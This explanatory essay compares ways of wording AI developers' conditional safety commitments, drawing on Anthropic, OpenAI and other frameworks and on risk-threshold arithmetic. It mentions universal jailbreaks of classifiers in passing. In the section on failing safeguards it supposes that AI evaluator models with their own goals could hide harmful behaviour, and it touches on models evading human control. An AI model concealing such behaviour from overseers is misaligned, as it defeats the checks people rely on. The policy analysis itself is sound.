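# Outcome standards and prescribed safeguards in conditional AI safety commitments

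## What a conditional safety commitment requires, and four ways to write it

A conditional AI safety commitment is a promise by an AI developer, or a rule that a government imposes on one, that if a model can do X, protection Y must be in place. People who work on AI policy call it an if-then commitment. X is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability such as being able to guide a beginner through making a weapon. Y is the required response, which usually consists of safeguards. These are measures that lower the risk from the model, such as training it to refuse certain requests or keeping thieves away from the computers that store it.

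Companies began publishing policies of this kind in September 2023, and by December 2025 twelve had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, helped start the practice. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish such a policy, including how they define and assess their thresholds, and to comply with it.

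A developer can write the promised part of a conditional commitment, the Y, in four ways. It can promise to install particular measures, to reach a particular result, to make a convincing case that the risk is low, or to match the best that others do. The choice determines what counts as keeping the promise.

### The original form

Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on conditional commitments in 2023, explained them for outsiders in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. His example is a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The threshold, which he calls a tripwire, is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He suggests reading "substantial" as more than 10 percent. He assumes the person has a college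 education, no deep experience in the field, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to work with.

The response has two parts because there are two ways around a model's refusals. Users can jailbreak the model by finding an input that gets it to give help its safeguards are meant to block. Anyone who has the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, can also retrain it until it no longer refuses. So Karnofsky has the developer release the model only in settings where a determined actor "would reliably fail to elicit such advice", and store it only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights.

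The promise gets its force from the next clause, under which a developer that cannot yet do these things should not deploy the model, or even store it, until it can. In practice this probably means pausing development once tests show that the tripwire is near. Of the twelve policies that METR compared, nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. Google DeepMind's 2024 policy, which Karnofsky quotes, allowed the company to "implement additional protocols", such as more precise early-warning tests, instead of stopping. Karnofsky accepted that a voluntary commitment might include an escape clause for use if a rival outside the system came close to building more capable models.

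The clause has already come close to being used. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) reported preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might meet the highest cybersecurity threshold in the company's policy. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) while it strengthened safeguards and drafted a new version of the policy.

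Karnofsky's main argument for the form is that people who disagree about the future can accept the same commitment. Someone who expects the dangerous capability next year expects the safeguards next year too, while someone who thinks it will never arrive expects to need little more than testing. The form therefore handles disagreement about the capability (X) well, but it settles much less about the safeguards (Y), since two people can accept the same commitment and disagree about what would satisfy it. Karnofsky lists how to tell whether mitigations are sufficient among the field's "huge open questions". His provisional answer for deployment is red-teaming, in which a dedicated team tries to defeat the safeguards and certifies them only if it cannot.

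### One threshold, four responses

Suppose a model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make a biological weapon. (The wording is close to a threshold called CBRN-3 in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy; the letters stand for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) A drafter could write the required response in any of these ways:

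- As prescribed safeguards: before release, the developer must train the model to refuse weapons requests, screen every conversation with a classifier (a smaller model that flags dangerous text), check the identity of any customer exempted from screening, and encrypt the weights.
- As an outcome standard: the developer may release the model only in a form from which a determined person with basic technical training would reliably fail to get weapons help.
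- As an argument standard: the developer must present a written case, backed by evidence, that the risk of the model contributing to a biological attack is acceptably low, and a reviewer must accept it.
- As a comparative standard: the developer's safeguards must be at least as good as the state of the art among leading developers.

Suppose a company has installed all four named measures. Its classifier blocks 99.4 percent of a fixed set of test prompts. Three weeks into red-teaming, two hired testers find a universal jailbreak, a single way of disguising requests that works for most of the harmful questions in the domain. Other leading companies use the same sort of classifier, and their testers have broken it in about the same time.

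The company passes under the first wording because it has done everything on the list, and the testers' discovery doesn't affect compliance. It fails under the second because anyone who finds a universal jailbreak can post it for a beginner to copy. It passes under the fourth today, but it will fail if a rival releases a classifier next spring that resists jailbreaks for months, even though neither the company's model nor the danger will have changed.

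Under the argument standard, a reviewer has to read the company's argument and judge whether the standard is met. The company might contend that the jailbreak took experts three weeks, that its staff would within hours spot and close an account using it, and that the answers left out the hardest laboratory steps. One reviewer could find this persuasive. Another could point out that nobody has tested the claim about spotting accounts, and ask the company to do more work.

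A second company, with the same model, gives access only to forty vaccine laboratories it has vetted, logs every session, and runs no classifier. It fails the first wording. It may well pass the second, if the vetting is good, and it has an easier argument to write for the third. It is hard to say whether it matches the state of the art, since no one else in the example works that way.

### Means and ends, narrow and broad

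Sorting these wordings on a single scale from detailed rules to general goals would conflate two separate distinctions. A committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science and engineering, distinguished the two in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018). The committee was asked to compare "prescriptive" with "performance-based" safety rules, but concluded that people used both labels too inconsistently for the comparison to make sense.

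A rule can require either an action (the means) or a result (the end). It can also be narrow ("micro" in the committee's terms), addressing a single contributor to the danger, or broad ("macro"), addressing the danger itself. Together, these two distinctions give four types of rule. The industrial examples below come from the National Academies, and the AI examples apply the same scheme to the biological-weapons case.

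| | Means: what the developer must do | Ends: what the developer must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow: one contributor to the danger | Install a particular type of valve. *AI:* screen every conversation with a classifier. | Keep sulphur dioxide emissions below a set level. *AI:* the filter blocks 99% of test prompts. |
| Broad: the danger itself | Establish and carry out a safety management program. *AI:* analyse how the model could contribute to an attack, and present the case that the risk is low. | Keep the workplace free from recognized hazards. *AI:* the release brings no significant rise in catastrophic risk. |

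The confusion does the most harm in the right-hand column. "The filter blocks 99% of test prompts" and "no significant rise in catastrophic risk" are both outcomes, and both leave the developer free to choose its methods. But the hypothetical company with the broken classifier easily meets the 99% target and would struggle to show that it meets the broader one. Other outcome standards fall between these two. The one in the example, that a determined person would reliably fail to get help, is much closer to the final harm than a score on test prompts is. It is still narrow in the committee's sense, because it covers what users can extract from the released model but not theft of the weights.

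An argument standard belongs in the bottom left cell, although it may seem the most goal-like of the four. The National Academies committee lists "safety case regulation" there, a safety case being a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. The developer's duty, whether legal or promised, is to analyse, write and submit. The regulation scholar Cary Coglianese, whose earlier classification the committee adapted, describes rules in this cell as "mandated actions aimed to induce managers to focus on the ultimate problem". A reviewer may refuse a case that fails to show low risk, and then the standard works more like a broad outcome standard with documentation requirements. The extent of this shift depends on the reviewer.

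The comparative standard has no cell of its own because it can specify either a means or an end. "Use the classifiers that leading companies use" is a narrow means, and "resist jailbreaks as long as the best rival's model does" is a narrow end. In both, the comparison sets the required level. The National Academies committee treats setting the level as a separate choice in designing an outcome rule. A regulator may base the required performance on what is feasible, what leaves a negligible risk, or what current technology can achieve.

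The table differs from AI policy in an important way, because the broad-ends rules in the committee's examples mostly take effect after something has gone wrong, through liability or penalties. The committee doubted that such after-the-fact rules could be the only control where the harm may be catastrophic. An AI developer that promises "no significant rise in catastrophic risk" has to judge before release whether the risk will rise significantly, without an accident as evidence.

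### Why flexible does not mean lenient

A rule is flexible if it leaves many ways to comply and lenient if complying takes little effort, and it can be one without the other. The National Academies committee illustrates this with car exhausts. The US Environmental Protection Agency set emission limits and let manufacturers choose the technology, which looked very flexible. In 2007 it cut one of the limits by nearly 90 percent. Only catalytic converters could then meet it, so most engine makers had to fit them. The committee observed that, for the time being, the limit constrained manufacturers as tightly as an order to install the converters would have. But a manufacturer that later had a better idea could use it under the limit, whereas under an order it would have needed a waiver or an amendment.

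Similarly, the standard "a determined person reliably fails" doesn't specify a safeguard, but it might still keep a model off the market for a year if no known safeguard meets it.

A specific rule can still be weak. A developer could comply with "Screen every conversation with a classifier" by using a bad classifier. A drafter can fix this by adding a minimum performance for the classifier. The rule then combines a means with an end, as the committee notes many real rules do. Vague rules are risky too, because officials may be unable to enforce them, as happened with the loosely worded performance standards New Zealand once adopted for buildings.

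We can infer very little from a commitment's label. The committee was sceptical of general lists of advantages for each type, and it found that regulators of pipelines and offshore oil combine the types, using narrow rules for hazards they understand well and broad ones for the rest. A developer could also combine them, encrypting its weights because a list requires it and making a reasoned case for how it handles the harder questions about misuse.

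### What the published frameworks promise

Companies call their policies safety frameworks. The main ones, as METR and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describe them, are these:

- Anthropic, in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, paired each capability threshold with "Required Safeguards" meant to bring risk down to acceptable levels (it rewrote the policy in February 2026).
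- OpenAI, in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, before deployment for models at its High threshold and already during development for models at its Critical one.
- Google DeepMind, in its Frontier Safety Framework, defines "Critical Capability Levels" at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm.
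- Meta, in its Frontier AI Framework, asks how far a model would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario, and promises to stop development if it cannot mitigate a critical risk.
- Microsoft, in its Frontier Governance Framework, grades capabilities from low to critical and checks before deployment whether its mitigations "effectively reduce potential harms".
- Amazon, in its Frontier Model Safety Framework, promises safeguards that "appropriately mitigate the risks", for example by preventing malicious actors from reliably eliciting the capability.
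- xAI, in its Risk Management Framework, leans more heavily than most on numerical benchmarks.

The Frontier Model Forum describes two successive thresholds in such documents. The first concerns what the model can do. The second concerns whether the model, with its safeguards in place, is acceptable to deploy or train further. The wording of the second threshold is mostly broad and mostly about outcomes, and its meaning depends heavily on the adverbs "sufficiently", "effectively" and "appropriately".

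Companies do define these words to some extent. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes the kinds of safeguards the company expects to need and how it will confirm that they are sufficient. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI claimed to have strengthened what "sufficiently minimize" requires in practice. But AI Lab Watch's commentary on that update, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that OpenAI never discusses what level of assurance would be enough.

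Newer proposals have the same gap. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for industry-wide standards. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the plan says developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and the first threshold should concern whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. This is an if-then commitment, and someone will have to decide what "sufficient" means.

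### Where the four views part

People who want the safeguards named in advance and people who want only the result stated disagree first about whether anyone knows today which measures will work on a model that does not exist yet. If someone does, writing those measures down gives everyone a clear duty with little downside, but if no one does, the list may bind a company to the wrong measures.

An outcome standard also works only if someone can measure the result before any harm occurs, and if a good score means real protection, not just skill at the test. Supporters of an argument standard doubt that any single measurement can establish this, so they would let a developer present many kinds of evidence. They then have to say how much evidence is enough and who is qualified to judge it.

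With a comparative standard, nobody has to define "safe". But the best current practice may not be good enough, and the standard could fall if the whole field weakens its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum raises a related worry, which it calls "risk creep", about developers who count only the risk their model adds to what is already available. A fixed baseline avoids this. OpenAI uses one for its High biological threshold, where it measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021. The Forum cautions that a fixed baseline could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards.

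Two further questions apply to every version: can anyone outside the company tell whether it has complied, and will the company still comply when that means holding back a finished model while a competitor releases one?

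## The case for naming the safeguards in advance

Safeguards can take years to build. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) estimate that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. A company that has promised only a result may not learn what the result requires until the dangerous model is finished, and by then it can only wait or release the model anyway. People who favour prescribed safeguards want companies to start earlier. If the commitment names a classifier and access controls, engineers can start on both before any model crosses the threshold, and managers can budget for them.

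In the post explaining its 2026 rewrite, Anthropic (2026) recalled wanting the first version of its policy to have this kind of effect, as an "internal forcing function". Requiring certain safeguards before a model could launch would show everyone in a large and growing organization that those safeguards mattered.

A list of safeguards also makes gaps visible. An employee who finds a product running without its classifier can report it without having to judge the biological risk. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised a channel for anonymous reports of non-compliance and required a designated officer to tell the board every quarter about any deficiencies in implementation. Both work better when there is a list to compare with what the company has built.

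Naming the safeguards in advance also lets a company choose them before it has a launch to protect. When a model is ready and a rival is about to release its own, the people judging whether the safeguards are "sufficient" have strong reasons to find that they are, reasons they didn't have two years earlier. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the October 2024 revision, asks whether the policy passes "the LeCun test", named after Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who doubts that the technology poses catastrophic risks. A policy passes if it would be enough even at a company whose leaders shared his doubts. A policy that requires "appropriate safeguards" fails because such a company could sincerely conclude that few were appropriate, while one that requires "a classifier on every conversation" has a better chance of passing.

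### What Anthropic's first list contained

Anthropic loosely modelled its scheme on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Each AI Safety Level, or ASL, matched a degree of danger with a set of protections. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. ASL-3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with search engines and textbooks, or that showed early signs of being able to replicate on their own.

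Anthropic made seven promises about the use of such a model, inside or outside the company. These were in addition to the ASL-2 measures it already took, such as refusal training and an acceptable use policy. A separate list covered the security of the weights. The right-hand column sorts the seven promises into means and ends.

| Item | What Anthropic promised | Means or end |
|---|---|---|
| Pass red-teaming | World-class experts try to extract dangerous help, probably for many dozens of hours per topic, and fail | End |
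| Red-team every form of access | The same test covers fine-tuning (retraining by customers) or released weights, and finds no practically important catastrophic misuse | End |
| Automated detection | Classifiers or similar tools look for attempts at misuse; inputs and outputs stay on file for at least 30 days | Means |
| Internal usage controls | The same detection applies to staff and distribution partners; someone monitors the logs for abnormal activity | Means |
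| Tiered access | Only a small group of vetted users may get capabilities relevant to catastrophic harm, and only under sufficient oversight | Means |
| Vulnerability and incident disclosure | Anthropic shares red-teaming results and threats with other labs | Means |
| Rapid response | Anthropic fixes a newly reported jailbreak promptly, for example within half the time in which catastrophic harm could realistically occur | End |

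The first two items are outcome standards, and Anthropic made no secret of it. It wrote that higher levels might demand a demonstrated failure to elicit catastrophic risks, "as opposed to merely a commitment to perform red-teaming". The last item is an outcome too. Its deadline depends on how long a catastrophe would take, which someone has to estimate. (A summary table in the same document mentions "maximum jailbreak response times", but the full text never gives a maximum in hours or days.)

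Staff could check off the other four items, but those require less than they seem to. The one on automated detection sets no minimum accuracy for the classifier. Its firmest number is the 30 days for keeping records. Those records help investigators after an attempt at misuse but don't prevent it. The red-teaming result was the item most likely to prevent the release of a finished model. Anthropic now describes early editions of its policy as having defined safety levels with "specific lists of required controls", and for ASL-3 deployment that description fits about half the list.

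The best evidence for lists is that Anthropic credits its policy with pushing it to develop more accurate classifiers, which it switched on with its other ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. The policy's 2023 list had named classifiers. But Anthropic rewrote the ASL-3 requirements around outcomes in October 2024, so it is hard to say how much of the push came from the list.

### What the rewrites took out

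Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in October 2024, replaced itemized measures with overall standards. In the change log attached to the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic calls the result "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused" and explains that it wanted to adapt its safeguards as its understanding improved. Models open to the general public still had to pass intensive red-teaming.

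The LessWrong post complained that the protections had become "more meta", closer to a promise to make a safety case later, but conceded that exact measures are hard to work out in advance. Commenters on the post discussed a claim by SaferAI, which rates developers' risk management, that the new policy was weaker and vaguer than the old one. One agreed that it was vaguer and thought the deployment standard was somewhat weaker, but added that the old policy had never really contained precisely defined measures. Another thought the new text was more specific where it mattered most, about which attackers the safeguards must stop and how Anthropic would validate them.

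One commenter in that discussion first criticized the new security standard as too vague, more a set of themes than an if-then commitment, but then added a correction. The commenter now thought that binding a company to particular measures would waste resources, because nobody knows which ones will turn out best. Looser commitments were therefore better, in the commenter's view, though strong versions of them would need outside auditors.

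Other critics who find the frameworks vague don't necessarily want lists of safeguards either. Pistillo's *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (2025) collects complaints that the policies are too vague and too hard for outsiders to check. Most of the complaints about vagueness concern the capability thresholds. Pistillo proposes a standard set of early-warning capabilities, combined with safety cases.

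Clymer and colleagues proposed minimum measures for developers whose AI agents do AI research, after a two-day workshop with 20 participants from academia, industry, civil society and government policy. By the time agents automate most of a developer's research and engineering, they want the developer to thoroughly understand how its systems are trained, tested and assured to be safe, and to have robust tools for detecting agents that egregiously misuse computing power. By the time agents could rapidly improve themselves or other systems to catastrophic capabilities, they also want the developer to quickly disclose potentially catastrophic risks to its home government and to protect its critical software from theft.

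Even this proposal, from a group looking for a bare minimum, mostly specifies results rather than techniques. The tools for detecting misuse "may include" monitoring systems or limits on the computing power for each experiment, but the developer chooses which to use. The clearest exceptions are disclosure to the government and a plan for restricting suspicious agents and shutting them down if necessary. The proposal is also voluntary, and its thresholds are meant for communication and don't trigger any duty.

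### How lists go wrong

Anthropic accepted from the start that a list of safeguards written too early may name the wrong ones. In 2023 it compared its scheme to building an aeroplane while flying it, and predicted that definitions of all the future levels would "almost certainly not stand the test of time". It therefore planned to define ASL-3 immediately, ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, and so on, so that it never had to write a list more than one level ahead.

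The schedule is a good answer to the objection if the company keeps to it. Anthropic dropped the commitment in version 2.1, at the end of March 2025, arguing that capability thresholds don't naturally come in discrete levels. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Less than a year later, with ASL-3 protections in use, it acknowledged that the higher levels were still "largely undefined".

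The ASL-3 deployment list aged fairly well. Anthropic wrote it about twenty months before activating the safeguards, and the company ended up using classifiers, the main technology on the list. The testing details dated faster. The 2023 policy set how much effort testers should put into drawing out a model's abilities (1 percent of the training cost) and how large a safety margin the tests should leave (a factor of six in effective computing power). Version 2.0 removed both figures, and Anthropic explained that specific methods may become outdated as research moves on.

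Companies can also satisfy the wording of a list and lose sight of its purpose. For example, Version 1.0 called for tests of dangerous capabilities every three months. Anthropic later reported that this had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing, and it lengthened the interval to six months. One round under the old rule had run three days late, which a commenter on the LessWrong post attributed to the difficulty of predicting how long thorough tests will take. The fixed interval made the lapse easy to see, but the delay probably didn't make anyone less safe.

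Supporters of lists reply that a list can be a minimum, with a broader duty added to it. Anthropic's list worked this way, since the company had to run classifiers and also show that red-teamers couldn't defeat its safeguards. A company under such a rule can't point to a completed checklist as proof of safety. But required tasks still take staff time away from other safety work, as the three-month rule did. A minimum probably works best if it is short and contains only measures that a careful company would want anyway.

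Well-chosen measures can still fail in combination. Refusal training is a sensible safeguard, but customers who are allowed to fine-tune a model may be able to undo it. Clymer and colleagues describe a less obvious case involving training methods that rely on AI models to evaluate other AI systems. If the evaluating models have developed goals of their own, they could fail to report harmful behaviour. The developer would then have every safeguard on its list in place but no working check on that behaviour.

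A drafter can respond by adding a test of the whole system to the list, as Anthropic did with its red-teaming of every form of access. This helps, but it works by adding an outcome standard. A defender of lists might reply that a list doesn't have to guarantee safety, as long as it catches companies that have left something out. That is reasonable where an omission is nearly always a mistake. But the hypothetical company that served forty vetted vaccine laboratories had no classifier, and it may have been safer than its rival. A list therefore needs a way to grant exceptions, and whoever grants them has to use the kind of judgment that the list's supporters wanted to avoid.

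### What "overly rigid" applies to

Anthropic explained in Appendix B of version 3.0, published in February 2026, why it had moved away from lists. It had found a specific list of controls "overly rigid" for defining the protections that future capability levels would need, and it preferred to focus on the kind of argument a developer should make. Anthropic kept this wording in version 3.4 that July.

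The objection is to lists for future levels, and elsewhere in the policy Anthropic still names safeguards for existing models. If a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, the company promises classifiers at least as robust as the first ones it built for ASL-3, access controls for trusted users who are exempt from the classifiers, red-teaming, bug bounties (payments to outsiders who find flaws) and various security controls. The specifics may change, but the measures must remain at least as robust. This is arguably firmer than the 2023 list, which set no minimum for the classifier.

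Anthropic's evidence against lists for distant levels is weaker than the phrase "we have found" suggests. It left the levels above ASL-3 largely undefined, so it can't have seen a detailed list for one of them fail in use. It may have discovered the problem while trying to draft one. Or it may have had the ASL-3 list in mind, in which case the objection would also apply to lists written a year or two ahead. But the change log doesn't identify any ASL-3 deployment safeguard that turned out to be a mistake. Separately, Anthropic retreated from its promises about higher levels partly because it doubted it could keep them alone.

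It also still names work to do for future models. For when AI could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams, it plans to keep comprehensive logs of its AI development, run exploratory security projects, and build an internal red team that finds more jailbreaks than the participants in its bug bounty programs. Its engineers can start on these now, which preserves one of the main advantages of listing safeguards in advance. But finishing them wouldn't establish that a model was safe to release.

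Supporters of lists can accept most of this and still object to the timing. The protections a company most needs to name early are those that take longest to build, so it has to name them when it knows least about the models they are for. Clymer and colleagues expect that defending software against the most capable cyberattacks will take years of concerted effort. A developer that waits until it can confidently list the safeguards for that level of capability will probably start building them too late.

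## The case for stating the outcome to be reached

A developer can promise a result before anyone knows how to achieve it. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to "sufficiently minimize" the risk from a model at its Critical threshold even during development. It did not yet know what safeguards that would require, so it also promised to halt development of any such model until it had specified them. A list of measures written in 2025 would have been guesswork, but OpenAI could promise to halt without predicting which safeguards would work.

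Supporters of outcome standards also point out that a classifier is useful only for what it prevents. A company that promised to install one has kept its promise even if users can get round it in an afternoon. If it had promised that determined users would fail, it would have to keep working on its safeguards. An outcome standard also gives the company a reason to drop measures that do little, which matters because safeguards can be expensive. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent. If that monitoring were on a list of required safeguards, OpenAI would have to keep paying for it even after finding a cheaper method that worked as well.

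Anthropic allowed this kind of substitution in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. It could give trusted customers a model with reduced safeguards if it demonstrated that other controls, such as vetting and monitoring users, would "provide equivalent levels of assurance". The hypothetical company that served forty vaccine laboratories without a classifier could comply with such a rule. If Anthropic discovered that a model needed protections the company couldn't install immediately, it could also use stopgaps that gave the same assurance, such as sending questions on the dangerous subject to a weaker model. Among stopgaps that were safe enough, it would choose the one that changed least for customers.

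One layer of protection can also make up for weakness in another. In version 2.2, Anthropic declined to fix a pass mark for red-teaming, explaining in a footnote that a principled one would depend on how good its monitoring was and how fast it could respond to jailbreaks. A jailbreak that works for ten minutes before staff close the account is less dangerous than one that works for a month. A list of prescribed safeguards can't easily account for this.

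### From "acceptable levels" to one in twenty

Companies promise outcomes that differ widely in breadth, sometimes within one document. Anthropic's general aim in version 2.2 was to keep risk at "acceptable levels". For a model that passed the biological-weapons threshold, Anthropic narrowed this aim to being "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question" and set seven criteria for showing this.

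Three of the seven criteria specify results. Red-teaming has to show that attackers with realistic resources are highly unlikely to consistently get information that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe, compared with other available tools. Anthropic has to find and fix jailbreaks before they meaningfully add to that ability. Versions for trusted customers have to be as well protected as the rest. The other four require a convincing map of the threats, several layers of defence, a monitoring plan, and documents covering models that run on a partner's systems. So even a policy that Anthropic described as outcome-focused required a good deal of process.

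OpenAI's 2025 framework also moves from a broad standard to narrower ones. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For each deployment, staff list the ways such harm could come about and choose safeguards for each. They then decide how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and set a threshold for it. These thresholds are narrow outcome standards, but OpenAI chooses them one launch at a time. It has promised only the broad standard in advance, which AI Lab Watch thought too little to make the framework "much of a commitment".

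OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* (2026) reported that the company's models were approaching or crossing thresholds from a document that largely dates back to 2023. No published replacement has turned up. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which announced on 1 September that Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, still linked to the April 2025 version. Four weeks later, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) that it was "working on a framework to codify these practices". The nine items dated 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* news page don't include a new framework.

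OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) sets out how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. In it, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model if the residual risk (the risk left after safeguards) exceeds acceptable levels.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, compared the frameworks of five companies with the EU's code of practice for AI developers. The entries below for Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI come from that comparison, which covers the framework versions those companies published between July and September 2025.

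| Promised outcome, from broad to narrow | Company and date | What someone has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Risk stays at "acceptable levels" | Anthropic, May 2025; OpenAI, May 2026 | How likely and how bad the harm is, and how much of it is tolerable |
| Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | OpenAI, April 2025 | The same, for harm on the scale of thousands of casualties |
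| The released model gives no significant help towards a catastrophic scenario | Meta, July 2025 | What an attacker could do with the model and without it |
| Safeguards withstand persistent attempts at misuse | Anthropic, May 2025 | Whether realistic attackers fail |
| The security of the weights reaches a recommended level | Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Which thieves the defences would stop |
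| The model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions | xAI, August 2025 | The score on xAI's test |

Reasonable people could look at the same evidence for months and still disagree about the first row, while someone with access to the test can settle the last row in a day.

### Turning a tolerated risk into a failure rate

Under its 2026 framework, OpenAI considers "the scale and probability of harm" when it judges residual risk, but it sets no numerical limit on the risk it will accept. A risk threshold would set one. The simplest kind caps the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. By that measure, a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people counts the same as a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of an attack that kills 10 million, because each amounts to one expected death a year. Many people would think the second much worse. To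 treat them differently, a drafter can set a separate limit on the probability of each size of disaster.

Suppose a developer will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model leads to a biological attack with more than 1,000 deaths. Assume that 100 people a year make a serious attempt to get the model's help, and that each one who gets it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of carrying out an attack they couldn't otherwise have managed. (All of these figures are invented.) Without safeguards we would expect 0.1 attacks a year, or one every ten years. The safeguards have to reduce that to 0.0001:

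required failure rate = tolerated yearly risk ÷ (serious attempts per year × chance that help leads to an attack)

= 0.0001 ÷ (100 × 0.001) = 0.001

They may therefore fail against one in 1,000 determined people. The next table varies only the chance that help leads to an attack, making it ten times higher and ten times lower.

| Chance that help leads to an attack | Expected attacks per year without safeguards | Safeguards may fail against |
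|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 determined person in 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 determined person in 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 1 determined person in 10,000 |

Probably no one knows the figure in the first column to within a factor of ten. If the number of serious attempts is just as uncertain, the required failure rate could be anything from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000. Fairly ordinary safeguards might achieve a rate of 1 in 10. Testing could hardly confirm a rate of 1 in 100,000, since even to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, a developer would need about 3,000 independent attempts by determined attackers to all fail.

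The tolerated risk is also open to dispute. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, asked how anyone would justify drawing the line at 10,000 deaths rather than 100,000, and who has the authority to draw it. A company might argue for a higher figure to escape stricter rules. OpenAI already uses two figures. Its 2026 framework counts incidents with more than 50 deaths, while its 2025 framework starts at thousands. Kasirzadeh also warned that a family of models could together exceed a limit that each model stays within. In the example, if ten developers each used their full allowance, the total yearly risk would be about 1 in 1,000.

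A supporter of risk thresholds can fairly reply that lists of safeguards have the same problem, only less visibly. Anyone who decides that a classifier and identity checks are enough has guessed how many attackers there are and how much the model would help them, without writing the guess down. A calculation puts the guess in writing, where critics can challenge it. It also lets a cautious developer add a margin, as both OpenAI's 2026 framework and the EU code require, by building for the last row of the table when the evidence points to the middle one. But a developer that chooses its own inputs can choose ones that give a lenient answer, and a number makes that answer look more scientific than a verbal judgment would.

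### Pairing a level of risk with a level of protection

Staff preparing a launch can't redo this whole calculation each time. SaferAI, which rates developers' risk management, favours setting the tolerated risk first and then translating it into pairs of indicators. Each pair consists of a key risk indicator, which is a measurable sign of danger, such as the model's score on a test of fixing failed laboratory procedures, and a key control indicator, which is a measurable sign that the protection works, such as the share of hired attackers who get past it. The developer commits that when the risk indicator reaches a stated level, the control indicator will reach a stated level too.

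In the worked example, a high score on the laboratory test might persuade the developer to raise its estimate of how often the model's help leads to an attack from 1 time in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The limit in the paired control indicator would then tighten from 1 failure in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. Nobody would have to debate how much better the safeguards should be while a finished model awaited release.

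The Future of Life Institute looked for such pairs and found them only in part. Anthropic and OpenAI had both halves, but mostly in words, and neither gave a clear mapping from its risk indicators to particular tests. Google DeepMind paired each dangerous misuse capability with a recommended security level and explained its choices. For models that might reason their way around human control, it required automated monitoring at the first of two levels and was still looking for an approach to the second. Meta described the catastrophes it feared and the scenarios that could lead to them, without any control indicators. (It kept the details of the scenarios to itself, citing security.)

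A recent proposal from OpenAI also pairs limits on AI development with a required level of oversight. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on limits they won't exceed until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a specified level, according to 24.kg's *OpenAI призывает принять единый стандарт безопасности в сфере ИИ* (2026). He would measure progress towards the limits partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. The news site People Matters reported that OpenAI regards perplexity as its closest approximation of a model's IQ. Its advantage is that different laboratories can all measure it. But it is only distantly related to any particular danger, and two models with equal perplexity could differ a great deal in how much they would help someone attack a power grid. Someone would also have to decide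 what level of monitoring is enough for each limit, which is harder than setting the limit.

### An outcome that nobody can observe in advance

The most obvious objection to a broad outcome standard is that a developer learns whether it has complied only by seeing whether a catastrophe happens. Kasirzadeh described Anthropic's first policy as a measurement model for catastrophic risk, which nobody can observe directly. The company infers the risk from test scores, red-teaming and the way it deploys the model. The inference can go wrong because the indicators don't track the risk (a failure of validity) or because different assessors draw different conclusions from the same indicators (a failure of reliability).

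Waiting for evidence doesn't help much. In the example, a model with no safeguards would cause an average of 0.1 attacks a year, so there would be about a 90 percent chance of no attack in its first year. Its developer could then truthfully report that no attack had occurred.

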